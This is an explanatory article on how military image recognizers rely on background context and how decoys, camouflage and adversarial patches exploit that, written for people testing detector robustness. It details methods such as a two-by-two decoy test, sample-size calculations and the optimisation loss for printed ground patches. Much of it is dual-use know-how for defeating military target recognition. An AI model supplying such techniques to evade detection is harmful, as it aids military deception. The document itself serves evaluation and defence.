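# Decoys and camouflage that exploit image recognizers' reliance on background context

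## How recognizers use a target's surroundings, and how an adversary can use that

An image recognizer is a computer model that finds or names objects in pictures. Armed forces use recognizers on images from drones, satellites and ground cameras to pick out tanks, aircraft, launchers and other targets. Many are detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and give each box a confidence score. Developers train a detector on labelled pictures in which targets appear in particular places, such as tanks along treelines and aircraft on aprons. The detector can learn the place along with the target. Its score then depends partly on context, which is everything in the image except the target, from the ground beside it to the whole scene.

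An adversary can exploit a recognizer's reliance on surroundings. A decoy, a false target meant to pass for a real one, may succeed partly because it is where a real target would be. A real target may escape recognition because its own appearance has changed or because its surroundings have. Anyone judging whether a recognizer withstands such deception needs to know both how often it fails and why, since different causes need different remedies.

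### From pixels to boxes and scores

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes YOLO, a detector whose later versions appear in much of the research on deception. The network divides the image into a grid, 7 by 7 cells in the original version. For each cell, it predicts two boxes, giving each box's centre coordinates, width, height and a confidence score. This produces 98 boxes per image, most of them on empty background. The network also predicts a probability for each of 20 classes, assuming the cell contains an object. Training pushes the confidence of boxes in empty cells towards zero, and the confidence of a box on a real object towards its overlap with the correct box (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together). To produce its final detections, the program multiplies confidence by class probability, drops every box below a threshold,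 and removes duplicates.

The confidence number is the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a box contains an object. Some newer detectors give only a score for each class, so the highest class score can be used instead in a test.

A detector can report a target that is not there (a false detection) or fail to report one that is (a missed detection). Both errors depend on the confidence threshold, which published experiments set very differently. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, counted errors at a threshold of 0.25, while Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, kept every box above 0.005.

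Mean average precision (mAP) avoids the need to choose a single confidence threshold by summarising accuracy across many. For each class, it combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects found), then averages the results over the classes. mAP is usually the main figure reported, but on its own it is a poor guide to deception. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021) points out that low-confidence detections of non-existent objects barely change it.

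### Why pixels outside the box affect the score

In most designs, the score of a box can depend on pixels outside it. Each unit in a convolutional network, the kind YOLO uses, depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. Adding layers widens that region, and layers that shrink the image widen it faster. Saha and colleagues note that the final units in YOLOv2 have receptive fields that span the whole image.

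Some pixels in a unit's receptive field influence its output much more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this influence as the derivative of the unit's output with respect to each input pixel. They proved for simplified networks that it falls away from the centre roughly as a bell curve. With n layers, the theoretical field grows in proportion to n, but the part with substantial influence grows only in proportion to √n. The ground next to a vehicle should therefore normally affect the recognition of that vehicle more than a far corner of the picture does. However, training can enlarge the effective region, and distant pixels can still have a small influence. Transformer detectors, a newer family, use a mechanism called self-attention to process information from the entire image, and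 *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) gives this as the likely reason for their better results on large objects.

Some detector designs exclude the surroundings. Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, compared three designs. R-CNN, an early detector, cuts each candidate box out of the image before any other processing. Faster R-CNN processes the whole image first and cuts the boxes out of the result. YOLO processes the whole image without cutting out boxes. They built a small network based on each design and trained it to tell pullovers from shirts in the top left quarter of a picture, with other garments in the remaining quarters. In training, the neighbouring garments always corresponded to the class. For the test, they swapped the neighbours but left the pullovers and shirts unchanged. The network that cut from the image stayed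 at 87.9% accuracy. The one that cut after processing fell from 99.7% to 1.8%, and the one that never cut fell from 100% to zero. A perfect correlation is an extreme case. When the neighbours corresponded to the class only three times in four, in both training and testing, they added between one and four percentage points of accuracy over a black background.

Kayhan and van Gemert also blacked out parts of everyday photographs, and YOLOv3 scored 4.7% better with the object hidden than with the background hidden. That figure calls for some caution, because a black rectangle still shows the size and proportions of the object it covers.

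A network's training pictures determine what it can learn from the surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gives the example of a cow that a recognizer labelled with a score of 0.99, in a picture it also labelled "pasture" and "grass". Learning cows from such pictures does not require a model to separate the animal from the grass.

Image recognizers can often identify vehicles in radar images from the surroundings alone. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked the vehicle out of each image and trained classifiers, which name the object in an image without marking its location, on what remained. They reached 73.3% accuracy on MSTAR, a standard set of ten military vehicles, where guessing gives 10%. On ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 civilian vehicle types, they reached 63.3%, where guessing gives 2.5%. The blank square was the same size for every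 vehicle, and on ATRNet-STAR a network given only the square's position reached 5.2%, so the blanking revealed little about which vehicle had been removed.

These networks were trained without vehicles, so the figures measure how much information the background holds, not how much a network trained on whole images relies on it. Shaya's test on unfamiliar scenes comes closer to measuring that reliance. In that test, the surroundings lowered accuracy instead of raising it. Networks trained and tested on whole images got 22.8% right, while networks given only the vehicle got 30.8%.

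### Near context and scene context

Near context is whatever touches or borders the target, such as its shadow, the earth under its tracks or a lorry alongside. Scene context is the rest of the image, which shows what sort of place it is. These categories resemble the local and global context described in *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications. Unlike the review's local context, near context excludes the object itself.

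No fixed distance separates near context from scene context. For roadside cameras, *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) reports the best estimates of a vehicle's footprint when the cut-out extended 10% to 15% beyond the bounding box, enough to include shadows and contact with the road. Kayhan and van Gemert got the best results on everyday photographs with 100 pixels of background on each side. Neither number applies to a tank in a drone image, so a tester should state the boundary used, in pixels or vehicle lengths. A crew can alter its near context without moving, but mostly has to move to change its scene context.

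### What an adversary can change

An adversary wants either a false detection or a missed one, and can work on the object or on what surrounds it.

| | By changing the object | By changing its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger a false detection** | A dummy with the outline of a tank | A crude tank-sized shape in a dug-in position |
| **Suppress a true detection** | Netting and branches over a tank | A tank parked among lorries in a car park |

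The inflatable decoys used in Ukraine belong with the dummy, and tyres laid on parked aircraft belong with the netting. Real cases often fit more than one column, since a good dummy in a good position benefits from both its appearance and its surroundings.

Unlike the examples in the table, which need no computer, an adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to change a detector's output. It can be fixed to the vehicle or aircraft itself (an on-target patch), which changes the object, or laid on the ground beside or around the target (an off-target patch), which changes the surroundings.

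There is little evidence that surroundings alone can trigger a false detection. *Hallucination In Object Detection* found that popular detectors falsely detect missing bicycle parts where those parts belong. The rest of the bicycle may cause these errors, but so may the position in the image, and the experiment does not separate the two.

### The same object in two places

Bayes' rule shows why a plausible setting could help a decoy. The odds that an object is a tank, after seeing it, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that appearance is for a tank than for anything else. For example, suppose the ratio is 20. Seeing the object then multiplies the odds by 20, so the final odds are higher in a setting where tanks were likelier to begin with.

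- In a car park, with prior odds of 1 to 100, the odds become 20 to 100. The probability of a tank is 20/120, or 17%.
- In a dug-in position, with prior odds of 1 to 2, the odds become 20 to 2. The probability is 20/22, or 91%.

In the car park, an object's appearance must be 100 times as likely for a tank as for something else to give even odds that it is a tank. In the dug-in position, the same object needs a ratio of only 2. A crude dummy may reach 2, and a real tank under a net may fall short of 100. This calculation assumes that appearance is equally strong evidence in both places, which may not be true if dug-in positions also contain wrecks and other tank-like shapes.

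A neural network can learn correlations between places and labels that have a similar effect, without calculating probabilities explicitly. *Contextual Object Detection with a Few Relevant Neighbors* (2017), whose method does calculate with probabilities, shows that the effect of context depends on how probable the object was to begin with. This prior probability is usually small, which makes it hard to infer that a neighbouring object lowers it further.

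Zlotnikov and colleagues scored how well each class of object fits each kind of scene by how often the two occur together, relative to chance. On unaltered photographs, detectors did best on real objects that occur in the scene about as often as chance predicts, rather than improving steadily as the fit improved. Average precision was 23% to 35% lower in the worst-fitting fifth of cases and 6% to 14% lower in the best-fitting fifth. They suggest that detectors learn narrow arrangements for typical scenes and do worse when a picture matches only in part. Crowding in typical scenes may also explain the lower precision there. A tester therefore cannot assume that a decoy works best in its most typical setting, and has to try several.

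### Telling three causes apart

A detector may miss a tank that stands in an odd place under a patterned sheet because it relied on context, because the tank looked unlike the images the detector was trained on (out of distribution), or because the pattern was optimised against a model. Reports often conflate these causes, but a tester who changes one thing at a time will see different results depending on the cause.

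Researchers can isolate a recognizer's reliance on context by keeping the target's pixels and replacing everything else. *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025) does this with random backgrounds, to check whether a detector still finds a car where there is no road. Zlotnikov and colleagues moved single objects onto new natural backgrounds and ran five current detectors. Missed detections rose by 90% to 227%, relative to each detector's count on the original photographs. On the worst-fitting backgrounds, the share of objects with any candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the mean score of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%, so lowering the score threshold would recover only some of the missed objects. Much of this decline did not show up in average precision. YOLO26M, for example, kept 93% of its average precision while its missed detections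 rose by 159%.

False detections also fell in the same experiment, by 33% to 61%. This is weak evidence that recognizers resist decoys, because the experimenters had chosen backgrounds with no detectable objects. Pasting can also leave seams and mismatched light that are unfamiliar to a recognizer whatever the background. Zlotnikov and colleagues varied the blending and saw the same trends. A tester can also check for this effect by pasting the target back into its original picture.

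A test for the effect of unfamiliar appearance keeps the surroundings similar and changes how the target looks, without using a pattern computed against any model. If the score falls on every background and recovers once the training set includes targets with that look, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. Military targets are prone to this problem. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that models trained on civilian images may do poorly on military ones.

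In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, retrained a detector to recognise camouflaged military vehicles. When trained on uncamouflaged vehicles, the detector scored 86.6 mAP on such vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. Training on pictures with computer-generated camouflage raised the second score to 69.9, recovering 13 of the 30 lost points. Not all of that gain came from learning what camouflage looks like, since drawing plain black bars over the training pictures raised the score to 62.6, presumably by teaching the detector to cope with partly hidden vehicles. Camouflage also lowers contrast and hides useful detail, and retraining cannot restore hidden detail. The vehicles were mostly still easy to see in these close-up photographs, so the drop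 reflects confusion between vehicle types more than missed vehicles.

The decisive test of an optimised pattern is to compare it with a control patch, a random pattern of the same size in the same position. If the control does as much harm, the harm comes from the presence of an added object. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), for example, an object pasted into a picture sometimes changed detections far away from it, and occlusion, context and interference between features were all possible explanations. Saha and colleagues pasted a computed pattern into the top left corner of each image, covering less than 6% of the area and touching no object of the class under attack. The mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 76.0 to 55.4. It was 76.3 with a white square and 76.2 with random noise, so the pattern itself caused the drop.

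A patch in the corner of an image can affect a distant object's score only through the detector's receptive field. When Saha and colleagues narrowed that field by shrinking the filters in the last layers, the patch lost its effect (59.55 mAP without it, 59.57 with it), though the detector became much less accurate overall. Nothing in the training images links such a patch to the absence of an aeroplane, so a detector can fail against an off-target patch without having learned to associate tanks with treelines. A good result on swapped backgrounds is therefore no evidence that a detector resists patches.

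Attacks that use optimised patterns also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of it, but may be able to submit inputs and read the results. For detectors, the distinction depends on whether the attacker has the model's internals. The corner patch was a white-box attack on digital images that used a new pattern for each picture. A single pattern per class, computed in advance, did about as well on new pictures, cutting mAP from 76.9 to 56.2.

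An attacker without access to a detector's internals can compute a pattern on a substitute model and rely on it to fool the target detector too, an effect called transfer. NIST's main reason for running a white-box test, in which the tester has the model's internals, is that it shows the worst case. A black-box test is closer to the situation of an adversary who has never had the model. A dummy tank or a camouflage net requires no access to the detector.

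## Testing with decoys in expected and unexpected settings

Any adversary can try a decoy such as a dummy tank. To find out how a detector will respond, a tester has to choose a decoy that suits the detector's sensor and try it in more than one kind of setting.

### What a decoy must reproduce for each sensor

In visible light, a camera records shape, colour, texture and shadow. According to the U.S. Army's manual on camouflage, concealment and decoys, *ATTP 3-34.39* (2010), all colours tend to merge into one tone at very long range, while in a desert a vehicle's shadow can stand out more than the vehicle. A crude decoy with the right outline and shadow may therefore pass for a real vehicle at a distance. Leland and Hanshaw's *Decoy and Deception Techniques* (1981), a review of decoys that the U.S. Army developed in the 1970s, reports that a fabric-covered dummy of the M60 tank generally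 deceived airborne observers from as near as 500 metres. That distance does not apply to a drone with a zoom lens, so a test should record how many pixels the target fills as well as how far away it is.

A thermal camera records contrasts in heat. Engines warm a vehicle, and metal heats and cools faster than the ground, so the contrast between a tank and its background changes a great deal over a day. A decoy that has only the right shape fails against a thermal camera. The dummies in Business Insider's *Why ISIS' fake tanks and bearded mannequins won't fool US warplanes* had this problem because they were cold.

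Radar responds mainly to metal, and the strength of the return depends on the metal's size and shape. Leland and Hanshaw note that a single corner reflector (metal surfaces at right angles, which send a radar wave back towards its source) gives a return equivalent to a tank's, though it looks nothing like one. It may work as a decoy against a radar that shows only a bright point, but an imaging radar also shows an outline and a shadow.

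Some decoys work on several sensors. The Army's inflatable copy of a HAWK anti-aircraft missile unit had the shape of the real equipment, the radar return of its metal parts and the heat of a running generator. Other decoys imitated only heat. A tester therefore has to match the decoy to the sensor before drawing conclusions about context. If a detector ignores a cold decoy in thermal images, that is little evidence of how it would handle a warm one.

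### Why doctrine treats the setting as part of the decoy

The U.S. Army manual says a convincing decoy depends on fidelity, or how closely its signature matches the target's on every relevant sensor, and on location. Its example of poor placement is a decoy tank in the middle of a lake. According to the download page for *ATTP 3-34.39 Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys*, a newer manual that is closed to the public has replaced this one. An older U.S. Army appendix, *Employment Of Decoys*, says a false airfield should have about the same relation to nearby landmarks as the real one. It also says a false installation needs tracks, movement and signs that people live there, because an enemy who compares photographs from different days will notice that nothing moves. A detector that works on single images cannot detect a lack of movement, so some of the advice applies only to human analysts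 and to systems that compare images over time.

British forces in Egypt relied on setting to deceive the enemy before the Second Battle of El Alamein in 1942. They parked lorries openly near the front for weeks. Two nights before the attack, they replaced the lorries with tanks under lorry-shaped canvas covers and put dummy tanks where the real ones had been, so that neither place seemed to change from the air. They also built a dummy water pipeline towards the south and drove real traffic beside it to make tracks. A captured German general later said he had expected the attack in the south and had overestimated Allied strength by at least one armoured division. Decoys are still sometimes placed in unconvincing settings. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* describes Russian decoys that stood alone in the open with little cover.

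Field trials give stronger evidence that decoys work than that their location matters. In joint tests that ended in 1995, US attack aircraft flew against targets before and after the defenders applied camouflage, concealment and decoys. According to the manual, correct attacks fell greatly, particularly when decoys were part of the plan, and the measures worked in desert, temperate and subarctic terrain. It doesn't give separate figures for well-placed and badly placed decoys. *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys*, a US Army staff college thesis, is more relevant to placement. It concluded from wargames and historical cases that decoys help when commanders build them into the scheme of manoeuvre. All of this evidence concerns people, though, and a detector may rely on the surroundings more or less than a pilot does.

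### The two-by-two test

The basic test covers four conditions, with a real vehicle or a decoy in an expected or unexpected setting. For each condition, the tester measures the share of images in which the detector reports the target at its working confidence threshold. A high rate is good for real vehicles, but every detection of a decoy is a false positive.

The rates below are invented for illustration.

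| | Expected setting | Unexpected setting | Worth of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real vehicle** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| **Decoy** | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| **Gap between real and decoy** | 0.10 | 0.25 | |

The difference across each row shows how much the detector relies on surroundings, since the object stays the same. Detection rates are higher in the expected setting by 0.30 for real vehicles and 0.45 for decoys. Within a column, the setting stays the same, so the difference shows how well the detector tells real vehicles from decoys by their appearance. That difference is smaller in the expected setting, at only 0.10. If real vehicles and decoys were equally common there, 53% of the detector's reports would be of real vehicles (0.90 out of 1.70). In the unexpected setting the figure would be 63%, but the detector would miss four real vehicles in ten.

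The expected setting raises the detection rate by 0.45 for decoys and 0.30 for real vehicles, but a rate that is already high has little room to rise. Odds allow for this. The expected setting raises the odds of detection from about 0.54 to 4 for decoys, a factor of 7.4, and from 1.5 to 9 for real vehicles, a factor of 6, so on that scale its effect is nearly the same for both. A tester should report all four detection rates so that readers can make either comparison.

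Whether a setting is expected depends on the detector's training images, which may not match an officer's sense of where tanks belong. A tester who has the training set can count how often targets appear in each kind of setting. Without the training set, it is safer to try several settings presumed to be expected and several presumed to be unexpected, and to choose them all before seeing any results.

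Two more sets of images make the table easier to interpret. The first shows the same places with nothing in them, to measure how often the detector reports a tank because of the place alone. If it reports one in a tenth of the empty dug-in positions, part of the decoy's 0.80 is due to the place. The second set shows a plain object of the decoy's size, such as a stack of crates, in the same places. Like the control patch in tests of optimised patterns, this object serves as a comparison, showing whether any large object in that spot would have triggered a detection.

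### Keeping range, angle and light equal

Comparisons down a column are easier to control. The tester puts the real vehicle on a marked spot with a set heading, flies a set route at a set height, then swaps in the decoy and repeats the flight within the hour. Alternating which object goes first keeps the sun's movement from favouring either one. For thermal images, the tester also needs to record the time of day and how long ago the engine ran. For radar, the tester needs to record the depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) and cover the same range of headings for both objects.

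Comparisons across a row are harder because moving a vehicle changes its visibility as well as its context. A treeline casts shade and may hide part of the hull, while a pale car park raises the contrast. If the detector misses a half-hidden tank, the cause may be that the tank is partly covered rather than its setting. The tester can record how much of each target is visible and how strongly it contrasts with the ground, then compare only images that are similar in both respects.

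A place may also be difficult for every kind of target. Civilian lorries are a useful check because they belong in the car park but not in the dug-in position. If tank detection falls in the car park while lorry detection rises, the likely reason is a mismatch between object and place. If both fall, the car park is probably a hard scene. Pasting the same target pixels onto both backgrounds removes differences in how much of the target is shaded or hidden, but creates artificial edges. A result that appears in both the field images and the pasted ones is more trustworthy than one that appears in only one set.

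### How many images the test needs

The usual formula for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂ gives the number of independent images in each cell:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size if it exists, with a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none. For 0.90 versus 0.80, the sum in the brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is 196, or about 200 images per cell. Larger differences need far fewer images, about 30 per cell for 0.90 versus 0.60 and about 15 for 0.80 versus 0.35.

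A small pilot can therefore show that the setting matters but be too small to show whether the detector can tell a good decoy from a tank. It is even harder to test whether the setting helps decoys more than tanks, because that comparison combines the errors of all four rates. If effects are measured as differences in rates, distinguishing 0.45 from 0.30 takes about 250 images per cell. If they are measured as odds ratios, 200 images per cell would leave the ratio between the two effects anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5, too wide a range to show which is larger.

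Pairing, which means placing the real vehicle and the decoy in turn at every spot, can reduce the number of spots needed. A difficult spot then affects both, and only the spots where the detector reports one and not the other count towards the difference. If the detector misses the decoy everywhere it misses the real vehicle, fewer than 80 spots can distinguish detection rates of 0.90 and 0.80. If the misses are unrelated, the test needs about 200 spots, the same as without pairing.

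All these numbers hold only for independent images, and successive video frames are not independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 200 frames in under seven seconds, all with the same vehicle, light and background and nearly the same angle. If the detector misses the first frame, it will probably miss the next. For clips of m frames each, a standard correction divides the total number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results within a clip, from 0 for unrelated frames to 1 for identical ones. For 10 clips of 20 frames with ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 200 frames provide about as much information as 19 independent images.

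Taking one frame per pass helps, but images from different passes over one site still show the same place. Two hundred images from four treelines are good evidence about those four but weak evidence about treelines in general. Similarly, a test with a single inflatable tank gives results only for that model of inflatable. The tester should spread the images over as many sites and decoys as the budget allows and calculate the uncertainty by site.

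### Moved objects and chosen backgrounds

The early experiments closest to this test used everyday photographs and no decoys. For *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an object out of one photograph along its outline, pasted it into another, and moved it across the picture in steps of 10 pixels. A typical pair of photographs gave about a thousand test images. They tested detectors, including the most accurate one in a public library at the time, that were trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. In some positions, the detector missed an elephant pasted into a living room, and in one it labeled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting cups and books elsewhere in the room.

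To measure these side effects, they moved objects across 29 images in finer steps and compared the new detections with the original ones. When matching boxes had to overlap by an average of at least 0.5, 20.6% of placements disturbed the original detections. This fell to 4.5% among placements where the pasted object covered none of the original objects. Most of the disturbance therefore came from the pasted object covering others, but a smaller part affected objects it did not touch. Requiring an overlap of 0.99 raises the figures to 75.6% and 22.4%, but that threshold also counts slight shifts of a box as disturbances.

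Rosenfeld and his co-authors examined the cause more closely in one photograph, where YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the detection's box left the label unchanged. Also blacking out the non-cat pixels inside the box changed the label to "cat", and then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed it to "dog". Pixels beyond the animal clearly affected the result. But no detector learns from its training pictures to associate random noise with dogs, so the last step is better evidence of sensitivity to unfamiliar input than of a learned link between object and place. Pasting a copy of an object elsewhere in its own photograph also changed what the detector reported, although the object plainly suited the scene. The researchers add that the cut edges may themselves have been out of distribution.

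Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used a better control for the edges. They sorted photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, cut out the objects, and pasted each onto a background from another picture. The new background came from a picture of the same class in one set and of a random class in the other. Both sets have the same cutting marks, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for five classifiers trained on the full ImageNet collection, and 13 to 22 for models trained only on the nine classes.

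Accuracy for the five ImageNet classifiers was 19 to 35 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photographs. In the control, where the new background came from the right class, accuracy was already 11 to 21 points lower. A tester who compares pasted images with untouched photographs would therefore blame context for losses that mostly come from cutting and pasting. The tester can avoid this error by comparing a target pasted into an unexpected setting with the same target pasted into another example of its expected setting.

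Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst backgrounds. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. Some insect backgrounds caused this error for as many as 52% of non-insect objects, though most did so far less often. The 87.5% figure counts an object if any background in a large pool succeeds, so it can be high even when each background rarely works. If each background had a 1% chance of fooling the classifier, independently of the others, an adversary with 200 to choose from would still succeed on 87% of objects (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The figure therefore applies to an adversary who can search through many backgrounds and check each result. The difference of 6 to 14 points is the better guide to what happens when a vehicle simply turns up somewhere unusual.

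### What later models do

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, but progress in classifiers has not yet removed the problem. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and models trained on images with text. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the gaps, and inserted new objects progressively less related to the originals. All 35 models became less accurate as the mismatch grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant, and the trend remained after they accounted for the object's size, position and edge visibility.

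Those figures can't be compared with the earlier 6 to 14 points because the newer test has about a thousand classes instead of nine. Its models are also classifiers, not detectors. The best recent evidence on detectors is an experiment by Zlotnikov and colleagues, in which moving single objects onto new backgrounds roughly doubled or tripled the missed detections of five current models.

Bersch and colleagues measured the distance between an object and a background by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognise each class. Two classes are close if the classifiers recognise them by similar features. These distances predicted the loss of accuracy. So did distances from several networks that had learned from images without labels, after a simple classifier was fitted on top. Distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts gave differently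 shaped curves. A list of unexpected settings drawn up in words, such as "tank in a car park", may therefore be a poor guide to which settings will reduce a model's accuracy.

The type of place also mattered. As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell for most backgrounds but rose for a minority. Most of the losses came from nature scenes, while the gains came more often from scenes with buildings, rooms and other signs of people. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. If the same holds for military detectors, a test with one natural and one built-up setting could not separate the effect of mismatch from that of the type of place. The test would need expected and unexpected settings of each type.

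### Laboratory tests with real and false targets

Very few published experiments have tested whether a model can tell real military targets from decoys, and none appear to have used physical decoys in visible or thermal images. Armies may well have run such tests without publishing them, but public research on military recognizers has focused on other problems. Stein and colleagues' test images cover 15 types of military vehicle, seven of them also under camouflage, but have no class for decoys. The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* compared six versions of YOLO and two transformer detectors on military vehicles seen from the air and from the ground, at different object sizes.

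Radar research has a practice similar to decoy testing. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) lists "confuser vehicles", which resemble the targets without being targets, among the usual difficulties for radar recognition, along with clutter and partial hiding. Confusers aren't designed to deceive, so they give a lower bound on the difficulty of decoys. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes an even easier test, which uses simulated background objects such as houses that look much less like vehicles than a dummy tank does. Two detectors trained on simulated vehicles in real radar backgrounds found 89.3% and 91.4% of real vehicles. When shown the background objects with no vehicle present, they raised only rare false detections, on the houses' brightest points.

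The only study to compare real and false military targets directly also used radar. In *SAR Deception Jamming Target Recognition Based on the Shadow Feature* (2017), Tang, Zhang and colleagues simulated images of two tanks, a rocket launcher and a lorry, and gave each a false twin of the kind an electronic jammer creates by recording the radar's signal and sending back an altered copy. The twin looks like the vehicle but has no radar shadow, because nothing is there to block the beam. Each of the eight classes had 360 test images, one for every degree of heading.

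A single network that sorted the images into all eight classes was right 88.13% of the time. It mistook only 6 of 1,440 images of false targets for real ones, but it mistook 306 of 1,440 images of real targets for false ones, and it recognised just 51.11% of the real lorries. A test that reported only how often decoys fooled the network would have made it look excellent.

Tang and colleagues then split the task, using one network to identify the vehicle. The program next reduced the image to three tones, for target, shadow and background, and another network decided whether the target was real. They report 98.89% accuracy for this version, though the figures in their results table work out to 99.4%. The program confused real and false targets in only one of the 2,880 images.

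The gain came from making the shadow obvious, which suggests that the first network had made poor use of it. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues measured how much the target, its shadow and the background each influenced a radar recognizer on two sets of military targets, and similarly found that the shadow appeared to matter least. A recognizer can therefore make little use of the deciding clue even when it is in the images. The test that produced the gain was mild, because training and testing used the same four simulated vehicles, at viewing angles only two degrees apart, with no variation in setting. The shadow also wouldn't help against an inflatable tank with a metallic coating, which blocks the radar beam and casts a shadow of its own.

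## Testing patterns laid on the ground beside a vehicle

An off-target patch has to lower the score a recognizer gives to a vehicle the patch does not touch. This is convenient for the side hiding the vehicle, because the vehicle needs no alteration and can drive in between sheets already on the ground. The difficulty for the tester is separating the effect of the pattern from the effect of just having paper on the road.

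Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, printed an early pattern of this kind on ordinary paper. When the sheet was in a webcam's view, YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects elsewhere in the scene, though the effect was weaker on objects farther from the sheet. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, worked outdoors and compared patterns on the ground with patterns on the roofs of real cars, viewed from above.

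### The detector, the two scenes and the two layouts

Du and colleagues retrained a YOLOv3 model, first trained on everyday photographs, on 20,306 overhead pictures of cars from the Cars Overhead With Context (COWC) collection. It reached an mAP of 0.50 on the 5,078 pictures they held back, about what YOLOv3 achieves on everyday photographs.

They then chose two sites for the attack. One was a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and the other was a car park with about 400 spaces, photographed from a drone at 60 m. They used 780 pictures of the street and 500 of the car park to compute the patterns, and kept 63 of the street and 65 of the car park for digital tests.

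The roof patch was a single A0 sheet (1,189 by 841 mm). The ground patch was three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, placed around three sides of the car. Du and colleagues made no strips for the car park because the cars there stood too close together for strips to fit without covering a neighbouring car. The strips have a combined area of 1.92 m² and the roof sheet only 1.0 m², so the two patches differ in size and shape as well as placement.

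The test conditions favored the attacker, who had white-box access and hundreds of photographs of the exact place where the patches would lie.

### What the optimisation minimises

The pattern starts as random colours. At each step, a program pastes it into a training picture at every car, at roughly its real size. To imitate the uncertainties of a real trial, the program varies the pattern's scale, brightness, contrast and noise, and rotates it by up to 20° either way. In one version it also adds artificial snow, rain, fog or autumn colours. The detector then processes the picture, and the program slightly alters the pattern, but not the detector, to lower a quantity called the loss.

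For a pattern P, the loss on one picture is

L(P) = max(S) + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

Here S is the set of all objectness scores the detector produces for that picture, and max(S) is the highest score anywhere in it. max(S) therefore stays high if a pattern hides one car while another still scores 0.9, or if it triggers a strong false detection next to the car it hides.

NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far the colour of each pixel in the pattern lies from the nearest colour a printer can produce. TV, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. It is zero for a sheet of one colour and far higher for fine speckle than for broad blotches. The weights δ and γ set how much printability and smoothness count relative to the fall in score. Du and colleagues used 0.01 and 2.5.

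### Two measures of a fall in score

Their digital measure is the average objectness reduction rate, which is the mean of (s − s′)/s over all the cars, where s is a car's score without the patch and s′ is its score with it. If one car's score falls from 0.95 to 0.57 and another's from 0.60 to 0.48, the reductions are 0.40 and 0.20, and the average is 0.30. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, however, the detector still detects the first car and misses the second, even though the first car's score fell more.

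The light and the camera shift between outdoor takes, so no frame with the patch has an exact match without it. Du and colleagues therefore divided the average score across all frames with the patch by the average across all frames without it, which they call the objectness score ratio. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. Suppose a car scores 0.90 in every frame without the patch. If it scores 0.27 in each of three frames with the patch, the ratio is 0.30, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the car every time. Scores of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.69 give the same ratio, but the detector finds the car in the third frame.

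Subtracting the ratio from one gives a figure comparable with the digital reduction, but only roughly, because an average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages.

A third measure, the normalised detection rate, avoids the problem in both examples. It is the share of frames in which the car's score reaches a chosen threshold with the patch, divided by the same share without it. Du and colleagues published it only for roof patches, so readers can't tell how often the detector missed a car between ground strips.

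### Strips did better digitally and worse outdoors

For the outdoor trial, Du and colleagues printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed at 25 frames a second. They fitted three of their own cars with patches and tested two of them, one grey and one white, with strips in the side street. The table gives the results for that street. Its outdoor rows cover stationary cars in sunlight, the only condition in which they tried the strips.

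| | Roof patch | Ground strips |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital reduction, optimised pattern** | 0.712 | 0.814 |
| **Digital reduction, random control** | 0.290 | 0.220 |
| **Outdoor ratio, grey car** | 0.251 | 0.429 |
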